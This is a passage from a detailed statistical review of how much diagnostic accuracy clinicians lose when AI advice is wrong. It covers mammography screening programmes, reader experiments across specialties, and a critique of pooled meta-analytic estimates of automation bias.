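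The radiologist's first answer is on record, so we can count harmful changes. We assume that the other 873 women whose warnings radiologists accepted had no cancer, which means that in each case the radiologist changed a right answer to a wrong one. There were at most 2,029 false warnings, so this happened after at least 43% of them. The consensus conference reversed most of these mistakes, but 337 of the women were recalled unnecessarily, or about 1.3 in every 1,000 women in the AI group and 3% of its recalls.

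The 43% does not measure the accuracy lost to wrong AI advice. The warning appeared only when a radiologist had judged the mammogram normal, so the radiologist was initially right about every healthy woman in the count. A reader study would also include healthy women whom the radiologist had already wanted to recall. A false warning is less serious than a false "normal" tag, since further tests can show that the woman is healthy.

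The 1,156 rejected warnings are harder to judge, because radiologists may have spared some women an unneeded recall and dismissed a cancer in others. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look for cancers among these women after two to three years.

### One Korean radiologist, before and after AI

In South Korea's national programme, only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader to catch a mistake. The AI-STREAM study enrolled women at six hospitals and included 24,543 of them in its analysis. According to *The AI-STREAM Study*, a summary on the publisher's website, breast radiologists interpreted each mammogram first without AI and then with it. General radiologists did the same in a separate simulation.

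| Reader | Cancers found without AI | Cancers found with AI | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Breast radiologists | 123 | 140 | 4.48% | 4.53% |
| General radiologists (simulation) | 95 | 120 | 6.31% | 6.89% |

CancerNetwork's *AI-Assisted Mammography Screenings Show Preliminary Detection Improvement* reports that 11 of the 17 additional cancers the breast radiologists found were invasive and six were ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not spread beyond the milk ducts.

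The same radiologist answered before and after seeing the AI's output, so this design could measure how much accuracy radiologists lose when the AI is wrong, but the published totals give only the net change. An increase of 17 detected cancers could mean that the radiologists detected 17 more after seeing the output and missed none they had caught before, or that they detected 22 more and missed five they had caught before.

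Cancers missed because of AI are also harder to count than cancers found because of it. When a radiologist recalls a woman because of the AI's result, further tests soon show whether she has cancer. If the radiologist instead withdraws a recall because of the AI's result and she has no further tests, any cancer she has is discovered only when it causes symptoms or another examination finds it. Early results will therefore tend to include the extra cancers found but leave out some of those missed. The researchers plan to publish their final results after 2026, using the national cancer register to identify interval cancers.

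The totals show that readers didn't simply copy the AI. On its own, the AI would have found 5.21 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 128 in total. The breast radiologists found 140 with its help, including at least 12 that it had not flagged. The general radiologists found 120, so they dismissed at least eight cancers that it had flagged.

The comparison may exaggerate the AI's benefit. Radiologists can notice something new on a second look at a mammogram even without AI, and they may be less thorough on the first look if they know that AI help is coming.

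### How often readers and AI disagree

A reader study from Singapore gives a fuller count of disagreements, although it was an experiment, not a deployment. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists read 500 mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it at least a month later. The radiologists and the AI disagreed in 16% to 19% of readings. The paper doesn't specify which session these figures describe, but they are consistent with the sensitivity and specificity of the readings with AI.

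| Who was right when they disagreed | Consultants | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI right, reader missed a cancer | 157 | 215 | 502 |
| AI right, reader raised a false alarm | 17 | 23 | 58 |
| Reader right, AI missed a cancer | 66 | 60 | 97 |
| Reader right, AI raised a false alarm | 79 | 82 | 181 |
| All disagreements | 319 | 380 | 838 |
| Share in which the AI was right | 55% | 63% | 67% |

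The AI missed 51 of the 250 cancers, a figure calculated from these counts and the readers' sensitivity. When using the AI, the consultants recognised 32% of those 51 cancers, the senior residents 29% and the junior residents 21%, but all three groups rejected between 86% and 89% of the AI's false alarms.

Those low percentages may only reflect how hard the cancers were to see. The radiologists had read the same mammograms without AI, so the researchers could have calculated the loss of accuracy, but they report only one set of disagreements. Overall sensitivity rose with AI in every group, including from 56.9% to 61.6% among the junior residents.

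The AI was right in most of these disagreements only because half of the women had cancer. If consultants and the AI disagreed at the same rates in a programme of 100,000 women, 600 of them with cancer, they would disagree about 9,700 times. The consultant would be right in 82% of those cases, nearly always because the AI had raised a false alarm. Only about 40 of the disagreements would be over cancers that the consultant had found and the AI had missed. A radiologist might go a year or more without seeing such a case, and would have little chance to learn when to distrust a negative result from the AI.

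### Contained or unmeasured

People who run screening programmes have good reason to think that the harm from AI errors is limited. They want to know whether women do better overall, and MASAI, a randomised trial, answers much of that question. Radiologists found more cancers with AI, and interval cancers did not become much more common. In PRAIM, the shortfall of 16 cancers among the tagged mammograms, even if the AI caused all of it, was small compared with the 204 cancers diagnosed after a warning. Where two people read each mammogram or a consensus conference reviews recalls, one misled reader doesn't always lead to a wrong decision.

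But studies still haven't measured how much accuracy clinicians lose when the AI is wrong, as was the case with the older detection software. This matters because good average results depend on the AI rarely being wrong, and a system can become less accurate when it moves to a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system in the British health service and found that mammograms at 12 live sites differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting. The AI may also be wrong more often than average for some groups of women. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that, among 18 women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips who developed interval cancers, the AI had given a low score or marked the wrong region in 15.

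The evidence of benefit also comes from few settings, despite the large number of women studied. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, points out that only one randomised trial, in one country and with one AI system, had shown an increase in detection. A programme with different software, less experienced radiologists or no second reader might lose more accuracy when the AI is wrong and gain less when it is right.

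Researchers could measure more of the loss without deliberately giving anyone wrong advice. They could run the AI on the mammograms of MASAI's control group and compare how many low-scoring cancers radiologists found in each group, but any difference could reflect both the AI's score and the loss of the second reader. To separate these effects, a programme could hide the AI's "normal" verdict from the radiologist in a random half of cases and follow all the women for two years. If radiologists found cancers that the AI had called normal as rarely as they did in PRAIM, the programme would need around 400,000 mammograms with that verdict to reliably detect even a halving of the number found.

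## Comparing the losses on one scale

Researchers have reported drops in accuracy ranging from about 1 percentage point, for dermatologists judging rashes, to 67, for optometrists reading retinal scans. Part of this range comes from how they calculated the drop. The 67 points are a right-wrong gap, which includes the benefit of right advice. Even a true wrong-advice loss is hard to judge in points alone, since clinicians who are right 90% of the time without AI have more to lose than those who are right 30% of the time. Dividing the loss by the unaided baseline allows for this:

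share of correct answers lost = wrong-advice loss ÷ unaided baseline

In the University of Michigan trial on acute respiratory failure, biased AI scores lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of 73.0%, a loss of 15% of their correct answers. In the later experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, poor predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points from a baseline of 62%, a loss of 19%.

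The table orders the main results by this share. "Open" means clinicians gave their own answer instead of choosing from a list, and "about" marks an estimate. The last four rows have no unaided baseline for the cases with wrong advice, so the shares in brackets use accuracy with right advice as the baseline.

| Experiment and task | Options, as scored | Errors | Compared with | Drop (points) | Unaided baseline | Share of correct answers lost |
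|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Groh and colleagues: rashes, dermatologists | Open | Natural | Same readers, no AI | 1.2 | about 27% | about 4% |
| Rainey and colleagues: bone X-rays | 2 | Natural | Same readers, no AI | 4.8 | 62% | 8% |
| Tschandl and colleagues: skin lesions | 7 | Planted | Same readers, no AI | 6.3 | about 64% | about 10% |
| University of Michigan: respiratory failure, diagnosis | 2 | Planted | Other cases, no AI | 11.3 | 73% | 15% |
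| Tsai and colleagues: ECGs | Open | Natural | Other readers, no AI | 9 | 57% | 16% |
| Novotny and colleagues: ECGs | Open | Planted | Same readers, no AI | about 8 | about 46% | about 18% |
| Jabbour and colleagues: respiratory failure, treatment | 2 | Natural | Other readers, no AI | 12 | 62% | 19% |
| Guo and colleagues: lung tissue | Mostly 2 | Natural | Same readers, no AI | 7 | 28% | 24% |
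| Bernstein and colleagues: cancers called normal on chest X-rays | 2 | Planted | Same readers, no AI | 18–30 | 97% | 18–31% |
| Maehara and colleagues: corneal photographs | 2 | Planted | Same readers, no AI | 18 | 56% | 32% |
| Kiani and colleagues: liver tumours | 2 | Natural | Same readers, no AI | about 27 | about 84% | about 32% |
| *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*: skin questions | Multiple choice | Natural | Same readers, no AI | 18 | 52% | 35% |
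| Maron and colleagues: melanomas and moles | 2 | Natural | Same readers, no AI | about 22 | about 56% | about 39% |
| Taib and colleagues: cancers missed on mammograms | 2 | Natural | Same readers, no AI | 32 | 71% | 45% |
| Alberdi and colleagues: unmarked cancers on mammograms | 2 | Natural | Other readers, no AI | 25 | 46% | 54% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues: simulated consultations | Open | Natural | Other cases, no AI | about 18 | about 30% | about 60% |
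| Bernstein and colleagues: healthy patients called abnormal | 2 | Planted | Same readers, no AI | 29–35 | 49% | 60–71% |
| Gaube and colleagues: chest X-rays, radiologists | 2 | Planted | Right advice | about 40 | none | (44%) |
| Dratsch and colleagues: mammograms, very experienced | BI-RADS category | Planted | Right advice | 36.8 | none | (45%) |
| Carmichael and colleagues: retinal scans | 10 | Natural | Right advice | 67 | none | (71%) |
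| Dratsch and colleagues: mammograms, inexperienced | BI-RADS category | Planted | Right advice | 59.9 | none | (75%) |

For the skin questions, the published counts imply that the language model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians were right in 48 of those 92 before seeing the model's answer and in 31 afterward. None of them corrected a mistake when the model was wrong, so the net loss was the 17 correct answers they abandoned.

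In nine of the 17 results with an unaided baseline, clinicians lost between 16% and 39% of their correct answers. This range can't predict the loss in a clinic, because many of the researchers chose which AI errors to include.

### Guessing and the number of options

Wrong advice can push a reader's score below chance, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. A reader who always follows wrong advice scores zero however many options there are, so the largest possible loss is the whole unaided baseline. The residents who judged corneal photographs, for example, scored only 33% with wrong advice.

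The number of options does affect how many correct answers readers owe to luck. Suppose that readers either know an answer or guess blindly:

unaided accuracy = share known + (1 − share known) ÷ number of options

On questions with two options, readers who score 60% know 20% of the answers and get the other 40 points by luck. On questions with seven options, readers with the same score know about 53% and get only 7 points by luck. If both groups keep the answers they know and follow the wrong AI on everything else, the first loses 40 points and the second loses 7, although they behaved in the same way.

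This may explain much of the difference between two of the skin experiments. Maron's dermatologists had two options and lost about 22 points, while Tschandl's raters had seven and lost about 6. On the simple model, lucky answers added 44 points to the dermatologists' accuracy and 6 to the raters', so the dermatologists lost half of their lucky answers and the raters lost all of theirs. Real readers can usually rule out some of the seven diagnoses, so lucky answers probably added more than 6 points to the raters' accuracy. Still, these losses don't show that the dermatologists were easier to mislead.

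Subtracting chance from the baseline before calculating the share does not work, because wrong advice can push accuracy below chance. In the respiratory failure trial, clinicians lost 11.3 of the 23 points they had above chance, or 49%. But the readers of the corneal photographs lost 18.1 points from a baseline only 6.3 points above chance, or 287%.

With two options, every mistake matches the AI's wrong answer, whether or not the AI caused it. With ten options, a match is better evidence that the AI influenced the clinician, but it isn't proof. In the experiment by Cusacovich and colleagues, family doctors could give any diagnosis, and they still matched 40% of the wrong suggestions that were hidden from them.

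### Mistakes that would not change care

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* points out that BI-RADS categories are tied to what happens next. Some neighbouring categories, however, lead to the same next step. Suppose readers give the exact category for 60 of 100 mammograms when working alone but for only 20 when given wrong AI advice, a loss of 40 points. If half of the lost answers were changes from 4 to 5 or from 1 to 2, only 20 women would receive different care because of the AI. Two experiments with the same loss in exact-category accuracy could therefore imply very different amounts of harm.

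Exact-category scoring can also hide harm. If a reader would rate a category 2 mammogram as 3 without the AI but rates it as 5 after seeing the AI's answer, both ratings are wrong, so the score doesn't change. But the woman has a biopsy instead of repeat imaging. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues measured the distance between the reader's category and the correct one, which would detect this change. A weakness of this measure is that it counts a move from 3 to 4 the same as a move from 4 to 5.

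Another solution is to score readers at the point where a decision changes. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* did this for nine radiologists reading breast ultrasound scans. The researchers split category 4 into 4a, 4b and 4c, in order of suspicion, and turned each rating into a yes or no at three thresholds. Senior radiologists had an advantage over the AI when the threshold was 4a or 4b, but not when it was 4c. The loss from wrong advice could also depend on the threshold, so it makes sense to use the one at which doctors order a biopsy.

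### What the share assumes

The share of correct answers lost depends on the baseline, which should come from the same cases as the wrong advice. In the respiratory failure trial, the baseline of 73.0% came from patients in general. If clinicians working alone would have been right about only 68% of the patients who triggered the biased scores, the loss would be 6.3 percentage points, or 9% of correct answers instead of 15%.

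The share lost is also a net figure. In the lung trial, pathologists abandoned 12 of their 34 right answers (35%) when the AI was wrong, but they also corrected four mistakes, which reduces the share to 24%. The figure counts a lucky guess the same as a confident diagnosis, though a clinician who gives up a guess has lost less.

The mammography figures from Dratsch and colleagues lack a baseline, so using them here requires the stronger assumption that radiologists were as accurate without advice as with correct advice. On that assumption, inexperienced radiologists lost 59.9 of 79.7 points (75%) and very experienced ones lost 36.8 of 82.3 (45%). Sánchez also uses accuracy with correct advice as the baseline, writing that the proportion of correct ratings "fell from 79.7% to 19.8%". If correct advice helped the radiologists, both percentage losses are too high.

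Experiments that did measure a baseline can show how much this substitution exaggerates the loss. The comparison below calculates the share both ways.

| Experiment | Share lost, using the unaided baseline | Share lost, using accuracy with right advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bone X-rays | 8% | 8% |
| Respiratory failure, diagnosis | 15% | 19% |
| ECGs, Tsai and colleagues | 16% | 29% |
| Respiratory failure, treatment | 19% | 38% |
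| Lung tissue | 24% | 77% |
| Corneal photographs | 32% | 59% |
| Liver tumours | about 32% | about 42% |
| Skin questions | 35% | 62% |
| Melanomas and moles | about 39% | about 59% |

In most of these experiments, the substitution makes the share 1.3 to 2 times as large as it should be. The overestimate is much larger in the lung trial because the AI's few errors were on slides that pathologists usually got wrong when working alone. The share isn't overestimated for the bone X-rays, but only because the AI happened to fail on easier images.

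If the Cologne figures are 1.3 to 2 times too high, the inexperienced radiologists lost about 40% to 60% of their correct answers, and the very experienced ones about 20% to 35%. This is a rough guess based on other specialties. The inexperienced radiologists would still be among the worst affected clinicians in the table, but their loss would no longer be far larger than everyone else's.

### One protocol in six settings

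Comparisons between specialties would be safer if the same researchers had used the same method in each. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) comes close. It combines six simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals in total gave their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's and could change their answer. The AI was simulated, and it was right about 80% of the time in the simulations for which the paper gives its accuracy.

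| Setting | Participants | Cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Knee MRI scans | 12 radiologists | 120 |
| X-rays of the spine | 7 orthopaedic specialists | 12 |
| ECGs | 21 medical professionals | 20 |
| Endoscopy (three separate studies) | 274 medical professionals | 30 in each |

Average accuracy rose by 2 percentage points according to the abstract, but by 3.5 according to the results (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1). The gain ranged from 1 point on the knee scans (not statistically significant) to 9 points on the spinal X-rays. Accuracy rose even in two settings where the AI was less accurate than the average participant.

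Cabitza and colleagues report the effect of wrong advice as the logarithm of an odds ratio rather than as accuracy. The ratio compares how often participants gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The combined figure is −1.83 in the text and −1.50 in the table, and the difference isn't explained. If the AI was wrong in a fifth of cases and participants would have been right in about 70% of those cases on their own, −1.83 corresponds to giving up about 15% of their right answers and −1.50 to about 20%.

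The paper calls this automation bias "negligible" because the log-odds were well below zero in every setting. But log-odds of zero would mean that participants gave up half of their right answers, so a negative value shows only that they gave up fewer than half. A loss of 15% to 20% is about the same as in the ECG and respiratory failure experiments, where the researchers considered it a problem.

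The loss was no larger partly because participants kept their own answer 72% of the time when the AI disagreed with them. This limited the harm from wrong advice, but it also meant that when participants were wrong and the AI was right, about two kept their mistake for each one who corrected it. Cabitza and colleagues therefore consider ignoring good advice a bigger problem than following bad advice. That may be true of their simulations, where good advice was about four times as common as bad advice, but participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which probably made them less willing to change it.

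By the same rough conversion, clinicians abandoned from about 12% of their right answers on the knee scans to 25% in one of the endoscopy studies. This range is much narrower than the one in the first table, so differences in method may explain much of the variation in that table. The six settings are less diverse than they sound, though, because nearly nine in ten participants were in the endoscopy studies. The seven spinal specialists judged only 12 X-rays each, so their result for wrong advice depends on fewer than 20 readings.

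### Direction and size across specialties

Accuracy was lower when the AI was wrong in all 17 rows of the first table that have an unaided baseline. Several of those losses could be due to chance, but chance alone would also produce some gains. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that separated right from wrong advice and cites nine of them as showing that wrong advice reduced diagnostic performance.

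In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after reading invented AI advice. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, and the doctors became slightly more confident. Since their initial accuracy could not have exceeded 100%, they lost at least 24% of their correct diagnoses and 29% of their correct plans.

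*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports that in 46 of 1,300 assessments, clinicians changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the AI's diagnosis. The AI had agreed with the clinician's right answer in 33 of those 46, so wrong advice can explain at most 13. Based on the paper's other counts, clinicians were initially right in 32 to 46 of the cases where the AI was wrong. In those cases they abandoned 13 right answers, which is 28% to 41% of the right answers they started with but only 1% of all assessments.

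Most of the contrary results concern false alarms. British breast-screening readers cleared more healthy women when the AI had placed false prompts on their mammograms, and pediatric radiologists made fewer false alarms on X-rays where the AI had raised one. A growing reluctance to call anything abnormal could explain both results. Accuracy losses on disease that the AI missed are more consistent, but the same reluctance would inflate them. The experiments on glaucoma and early retinopathy found no significant average loss, though both could have missed a moderate one.

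Treatment decisions provide a different kind of exception. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the physicians chose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had rated the 14 to 16 possible choices in advance, so the scoring didn't require a match with a single answer.

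Working alone, physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. With the AI's recommendations they did so 56.3% of the time, although those recommendations were optimal in only 31.8% of decisions. So poor advice did not lower their overall accuracy, and the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.077). When a recommendation was poor, physicians often seem to have started from it and chosen a slightly different dose or combination, which was usually better than a more distant choice. Clinicians can't adjust a wrong answer this way when the question is yes or no, such as whether a mole is a melanoma.

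The sepsis result doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy when the AI's recommendations were poor. If physicians were right every time the AI was, their overall accuracy of 56.3% means they were right in about 36% of the remaining decisions. That would be 11 points below their unaided accuracy, assuming those cases were no harder than the rest. This is the largest loss consistent with the averages. The actual loss was probably smaller, because physicians chose the recommended treatment in only 27% of decisions.

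The size of the loss varies far more than its direction, and specialty doesn't explain the variation. In the skin experiments alone, the loss ranges from about 4% to 39% of correct answers, which covers most of the range in the table. Those experiments differed in the number of options, the choice of errors and the difficulty of the images. This evidence doesn't support ranking specialties by how easily their doctors are misled.

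### Experience as protection

Inexperienced clinicians often do worse than experienced ones when the advice is wrong, but they also tend to do worse without advice. How much experience seems to protect clinicians therefore depends on how the loss is measured. Suppose that the very experienced and the inexperienced radiologists in Cologne both lost about 25 points, from unaided baselines of 70% and 45%. Measured in points, experience would have given no protection. But the very experienced would have lost about 36% of their correct answers and the inexperienced about 56%, so by that measure experience would have protected them a good deal.

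In some experiments with better baselines, wrong AI output did affect experienced clinicians less. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false marks made inexperienced readers more suspicious of healthy arteries but did not change very experienced readers' ratings. Corneal specialists lost 12% of their correct answers and residents 38%. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students deferred to it more. The scoping review also reports that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, but cites only two studies.

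Other results don't fit. The most discriminating mammogram readers lost the most accuracy on difficult cancers when they used early detection software, and no personal characteristic that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who would follow wrong advice on chest X-rays. The British breast-screening readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still lost 45% of their correct answers on cancers that the AI missed. Only three of the 46 physicians who answered the skin questions were residents, and 20 had practiced for at least ten years after residency, yet the group lost 35% of its correct answers when the language model was wrong.

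The effect also doesn't always grow steadily with training. In the ear experiment, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of disagreements, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. These rates combine right and wrong advice, so they don't measure the loss. Junior residents were much worse than the other two groups at choosing when to reject the AI's diagnosis. They were right in only 8 of the 48 cases where they rejected it (17%), compared with 42% for professors and 47% for senior residents.

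The results for the corneal photographs suggest that skill at the particular task may protect clinicians more than years of practice do. But the evidence on specialists comes from only seven corneal specialists, five very experienced radiologists in Cologne and three in the aneurysm experiment. These groups are too small to show whether experts lose no accuracy or just lose less than others.

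## How reliable the pooled estimates are

A meta-analysis combines several studies into one pooled estimate, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. Most experiments on wrong AI advice are small, so a good pooled estimate would be valuable. Two pooled estimates seem to disagree badly. In one, wrong advice made wrong decisions 26% more common, while in the other the odds ratio was 4.89, which sounds like a fivefold effect.

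### The four studies behind the 26%

The lower figure comes from *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of 74 studies of how people use automated advice. Only about 30 of the 74 were in health care, and many of the rest were in aviation. The researchers pooled four healthcare studies, chosen for their quality and similar methods. All four compared clinicians with computer output to a control group without it.

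Three of the four studies were about electrocardiograms (ECGs): Tsai's trial, Southern and Arnsten's, and Hillson, Connelly and Liu's *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions* (1995), which had the most weight. Hillson and colleagues gave 40 primary-care physicians ten written cases with ECGs, and half also saw the computer's reports. The fourth study, by Sowan and colleagues (2006), tested nurses checking drug infusions for children.

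| Study | Wrong decisions with computer output | Wrong decisions in control group | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hillson and colleagues | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) | 1.24 (1.02–1.51) | 43% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) | 1.19 (0.96–1.48) | 34% |
| Sowan and colleagues | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) | 1.31 (0.92–1.87) | 13% |
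| Southern and Arnsten | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) | 1.57 (1.05–2.37) | 10% |
| Pooled | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) | 1.26 (1.11–1.44) | 100% |

The infusion study fits poorly in this table. The nurses were not making a diagnosis but checking for mistakes in how a drug was being given, using either a computer-generated or a handwritten order. The mistakes seem to have been in the infusions, not in the computer's orders. Leaving the study out hardly changes the result. The other three studies give a relative risk of 1.26 (1.10 to 1.44).

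Another problem is that the Southern and Arnsten row seems to count each resident twice, once for reading the ECG as ischaemia and once for recommending revascularization. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* had 105 participants, 56 with the computer's wrong interpretation and 49 without it, but the row contains exactly twice as many decisions. The relative risk was about 1.2 for the reading and 3.0 for the recommendation, so 1.57 combines two quite different results. The two remaining studies, by Hillson and Tsai, give a pooled relative risk of 1.22 (1.06 to 1.41).

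The relative risk also depends on which outcome is counted. Tsai's row counts all wrong answers. Residents in that trial agreed with the computer's mistake 68% of the time with the interpretation and 35% of the time without it. If Goddard and colleagues had counted those agreements instead, the trial's relative risk would have been 1.9.

The 26% figure is reasonably sound as arithmetic, but it describes a narrow set of experiments. ECGs account for 87% of the weight, and the literature search ended in January 2010, before deep learning reached medicine. Rosbach and colleagues still cite the figure in their 2026 paper on tumour cells, though they credit it to a later review by Lyell and Coiera.

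### Converting the 26% into a loss

A relative risk of 1.26 is easy to misread as a loss of 26 percentage points. It multiplies the error rate, so the loss depends on how often clinicians are wrong without advice:

wrong-advice loss = unaided error rate × (relative risk − 1)

| Unaided error rate | Error rate with wrong advice | Wrong-advice loss (points) | Share of correct answers lost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
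| 5% | 6% | 1 | 1% |
| 27% | 34% | 7 | 10% |
| 50% | 63% | 13 | 26% |
| 70% | 88% | 18 | 61% |

The same 26% increase in errors can therefore mean that clinicians lose almost none of their correct answers or most of them. The relative risk also cannot be the same everywhere, because multiplying an 80% error rate by 1.26 would give a rate above 100%.

The pooled relative risk of 1.26 could also badly understate the harm when clinicians are very accurate on their own. The control groups in the four pooled studies were wrong in 26% to 70% of their decisions. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists working alone missed only 2.7% of the cancers that the AI would later call normal. A relative risk of 1.26 would raise that to 3.4%, but they missed 21% to 33% when shown the wrong result, or 8 to 12 times as many.

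### The radiology poster

The odds ratio of 4.89 (confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18) comes from a student-conference poster, *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), which pooled five studies of mammography, chest X-rays and MRI. The abstract doesn't name the studies, but one is clearly the Cologne mammography experiment. The abstract reports the same drop in accuracy among inexperienced radiologists, from 79.7% to 19.8%, and gives an odds ratio of 15.57 for it.

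The odds of a correct rating were 3.93 (79.7 to 20.3) when the suggestion was right and 0.247 (19.8 to 80.2) when it was wrong, a ratio of about 15.9. The poster's figure is 15.57, and small differences in how the researchers rounded or counted the ratings could explain the gap.

That entry compares wrong advice with right advice because the experiment had no unaided baseline. If the radiologists would have been right 50% of the time without advice, the odds ratio for wrong advice against no advice would be about 4. At 35%, it would be about 2.

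The other four entries may have the same problem. If they all do, the 4.89 is a pooled gap between right and wrong advice, but if some compare wrong advice with no advice, it is an average of two different quantities. In both cases, it doesn't measure how much accuracy clinicians lose when the advice is wrong.

### Comparing like with like

Five of the experiments described earlier measured accuracy with no advice, right advice and wrong advice, so their results can be expressed either as Goddard and colleagues did or in the way that produced the poster's 15.57. The table shows how many times as often clinicians made errors with wrong advice, and the corresponding odds ratios. In the two respiratory failure experiments, the "right" advice was sometimes wrong.

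| Experiment | Error-rate ratio, wrong against none | Error-rate ratio, wrong against right | Odds ratio, wrong against none | Odds ratio, wrong against right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ECGs, Tsai and colleagues | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Respiratory failure, diagnosis | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Respiratory failure, treatment | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Melanomas and moles | about 1.5 | about 3.7 | about 2.5 | about 8.8 |
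| Corneal photographs | 1.4 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 19 |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | unknown | 4.0 | unknown | 15.9 |

The same ophthalmologists' readings of the same corneal photographs can give a ratio of 1.4 or 19, depending on the calculation. Most of the increase comes from changing the comparison, because the photographs with wrong advice were also harder. The rest comes from using odds.

The totals from the four pooled studies correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.6, which is close to the other odds ratios comparing wrong advice with no advice. The poster's 4.89 is well within the range for wrong advice compared with correct advice. The two pooled estimates may therefore not conflict, because they may come from different comparisons.

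The results still vary when every experiment uses the same comparison. Of the 17 results compared earlier that have an unaided baseline, 13 have an error-rate ratio between about 1.1 and 1.7, and the median is about 1.4. The median is slightly higher than the pooled estimate of 1.26 but inside its confidence interval. It isn't a new pooled estimate, because it doesn't account for the size of each experiment and includes Tsai's trial, which is also one of the original four.

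The lowest of the other four ratios is 1.02, for dermatologists judging rashes. They were wrong about 73% of the time on their own, so their ratio could not have been much above 1.4. The three highest are 2.1 for missed breast cancers, 2.7 for liver tumours and 8 to 12 for missed lung cancers. The clinicians in those experiments made few mistakes alone, which allows much larger ratios. Differences in the unaided baseline therefore explain part of the remaining spread, but not all of it. Clinicians judging bone X-rays and those choosing treatments for respiratory failure were both wrong about 38% of the time without AI, yet wrong output reduced accuracy by about 5 points in one group and 12 in the other.

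### How much the true effect varies

Studies can give different results because of chance, or because the true effect differs between them. Statisticians call the second kind of variation heterogeneity. To test for it, they calculate a statistic, Q, which measures how far the results are from the pooled estimate, allowing for each study's precision. If only chance were at work, Q would on average equal the number of studies minus one. A related statistic, I², estimates the share of the variation that chance doesn't explain:

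I² = (Q − (number of studies − 1)) ÷ Q, or zero if this is negative

Goddard and colleagues got a Q of 1.51 across four studies, when chance alone would produce about 3, so I² was 0%. Four studies are too few to show much about how well the results agree. By a common formula, the 95% confidence interval for I² runs from 0% to about 85%.

I² is also widely misunderstood. Brini and Leung (2026) point out in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* that it is a proportion and doesn't show how large the differences between studies are. In very large studies, there is so little chance variation that I² can be 90% even if the true losses are all between 10 and 12 points.

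The prediction interval is more useful than the confidence interval for judging what to expect in a new setting, because it estimates where the true effect would lie in a new, similar study. The confidence interval describes only the average. Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy by 12 points on average, and the true loss varies between settings with a standard deviation of 8 points. With enough experiments, researchers could narrow the estimated average to between 11 and 13 points, but the range for a single hospital would still run from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 28.

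When there are few studies, the confidence interval for the average is often too narrow. Brini and Leung say that the usual DerSimonian-Laird method tends to underestimate the variation between studies when there are fewer than about ten, and they prefer the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method. Applying it to the four studies widens the interval slightly, from 1.11–1.44 to 1.09–1.46, and a more cautious version gives 1.03–1.55. All three intervals are above 1, so the conclusion that wrong advice raises the error rate still holds.

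A standard formula gives a prediction interval of roughly 0.95 to 1.67, even with the estimated variation between studies set to zero. Because this interval includes 1, wrong advice may do no harm in some similar settings. The limits are rough, since four studies are too few for a dependable prediction interval.

### Pooled estimates of the overall benefit

Other meta-analyses compare how well clinicians do with and without AI, averaged over right and wrong output. The most recent, *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026), pooled five randomised trials, most of them about chest X-rays. Accuracy was 0.182 standard deviations higher with AI (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.362). If scores follow a bell curve, the average score with AI would be higher than about 57% of the scores without it.

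The prediction interval ran from −0.24 to 0.60, so AI could lower accuracy in some settings. The negative part of that range doesn't measure the harm from wrong advice, and an overall average can hide that harm. According to the paper, its analysis can't directly address automation bias.

Its figures are also inconsistent. The four trials of deep-learning systems averaged 0.381, and the fifth trial's result was 0.022. For all five to average 0.182, the fifth would need more than half of the weight, but it had only 58 of the 12,657 participants. The participants are also not comparable, because those 58 were physicians and most of the others were patients.

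### Repeated readers and cases

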